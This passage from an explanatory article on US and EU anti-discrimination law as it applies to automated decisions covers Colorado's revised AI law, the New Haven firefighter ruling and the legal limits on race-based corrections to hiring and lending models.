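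Colorado has dropped this kind of duty from its broader AI law. The 2024 version would have required organisations to review high-risk systems for discrimination every year. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law mainly requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and offer human review. These rights help someone whose file contains a mistake, but reviewing files one at a time is a poor way to find differences in outcomes between groups.

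### Can a correction be unlawful?

An organisation that finds a disparity may break the law by removing it. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did much better than Black ones. Fearing a disparate-impact lawsuit, the city threw out the results. The firefighters who would have been promoted sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against them because of their race. Before an employer discards results for this reason, it needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court did not decide whether disparate-impact law itself conflicts with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's warning that a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" was coming.

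What matters legally is how the organisation uses group membership.

| Use of race data | Example | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a gap | Comparing interview rates | Generally lawful |
| Choosing a rule that applies equally to everyone | Dropping a question that doesn't predict job performance | Usually defensible |
| Training a model | Giving past cases different weights by race | Unsettled |
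| Deciding individual cases | Setting a lower pass mark for one race | Banned for employment tests since 1991 |

Many of the lending simulations in fairness research set separate thresholds for Black and white applicants, which a US lender generally could not do. Special-purpose credit programmes used to offer a limited exception, but the CFPB's new rule prohibits or restricts programmes that select customers by race, sex or religion, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. In employment, the Supreme Court has allowed voluntary preferences only when they address a clear imbalance in a traditionally segregated job, are temporary and limited, and do not unduly harm other workers, according to ASE's *What's New at the EEOC*. The EEOC has withdrawn its guidelines on such plans, which removes a safe harbour for employers but does not make the plans illegal.

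The best argument against group-based correction is that some people lose opportunities because of their group. The employer in the earlier example, which has 80 interviews to offer, could reach the four-fifths ratio by interviewing 23 Black applicants instead of 20 and 57 white applicants instead of 60. Three white applicants who had done nothing wrong would then lose an interview because of their race. Changing three decisions is also much cheaper than proving that the model predicts job performance, so the threat of liability can push employers to adopt undisclosed quotas. The Office of Legal Counsel specifically objects to this pressure, and its objection holds even if the employer means well.

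Defenders of disparate-impact law can reply that it doesn't require quotas. An employer may keep a model it can justify, and the third step directs the employer towards a better rule for everyone. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a health algorithm to predict illness instead of cost, more Black patients qualified, but no patient's score depended on race. Proof of intent is also a poor test for software, because a model can learn to penalise applicants from certain neighbourhoods without anyone intending it. A law that covers only intentional discrimination would leave those applicants without a remedy.

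Both arguments are strong, but they mostly concern different corrections. The first is persuasive against lowering one group's pass mark but much weaker against replacing a bad prediction target. The second justifies searching for better rules, but it doesn't resolve cases where none exists. If two groups' base rates differ and the model measures them well, the employer may have to choose between accepting the gap, treating individuals differently by race, and paying for something else, such as training people before they apply.

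The EU's Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women in 1995, but in 1997 it accepted one that left room to consider each candidate individually. Article 4a lets organisations use sensitive data to correct bias, but it doesn't settle whether they may apply a different threshold to each ethnic group.
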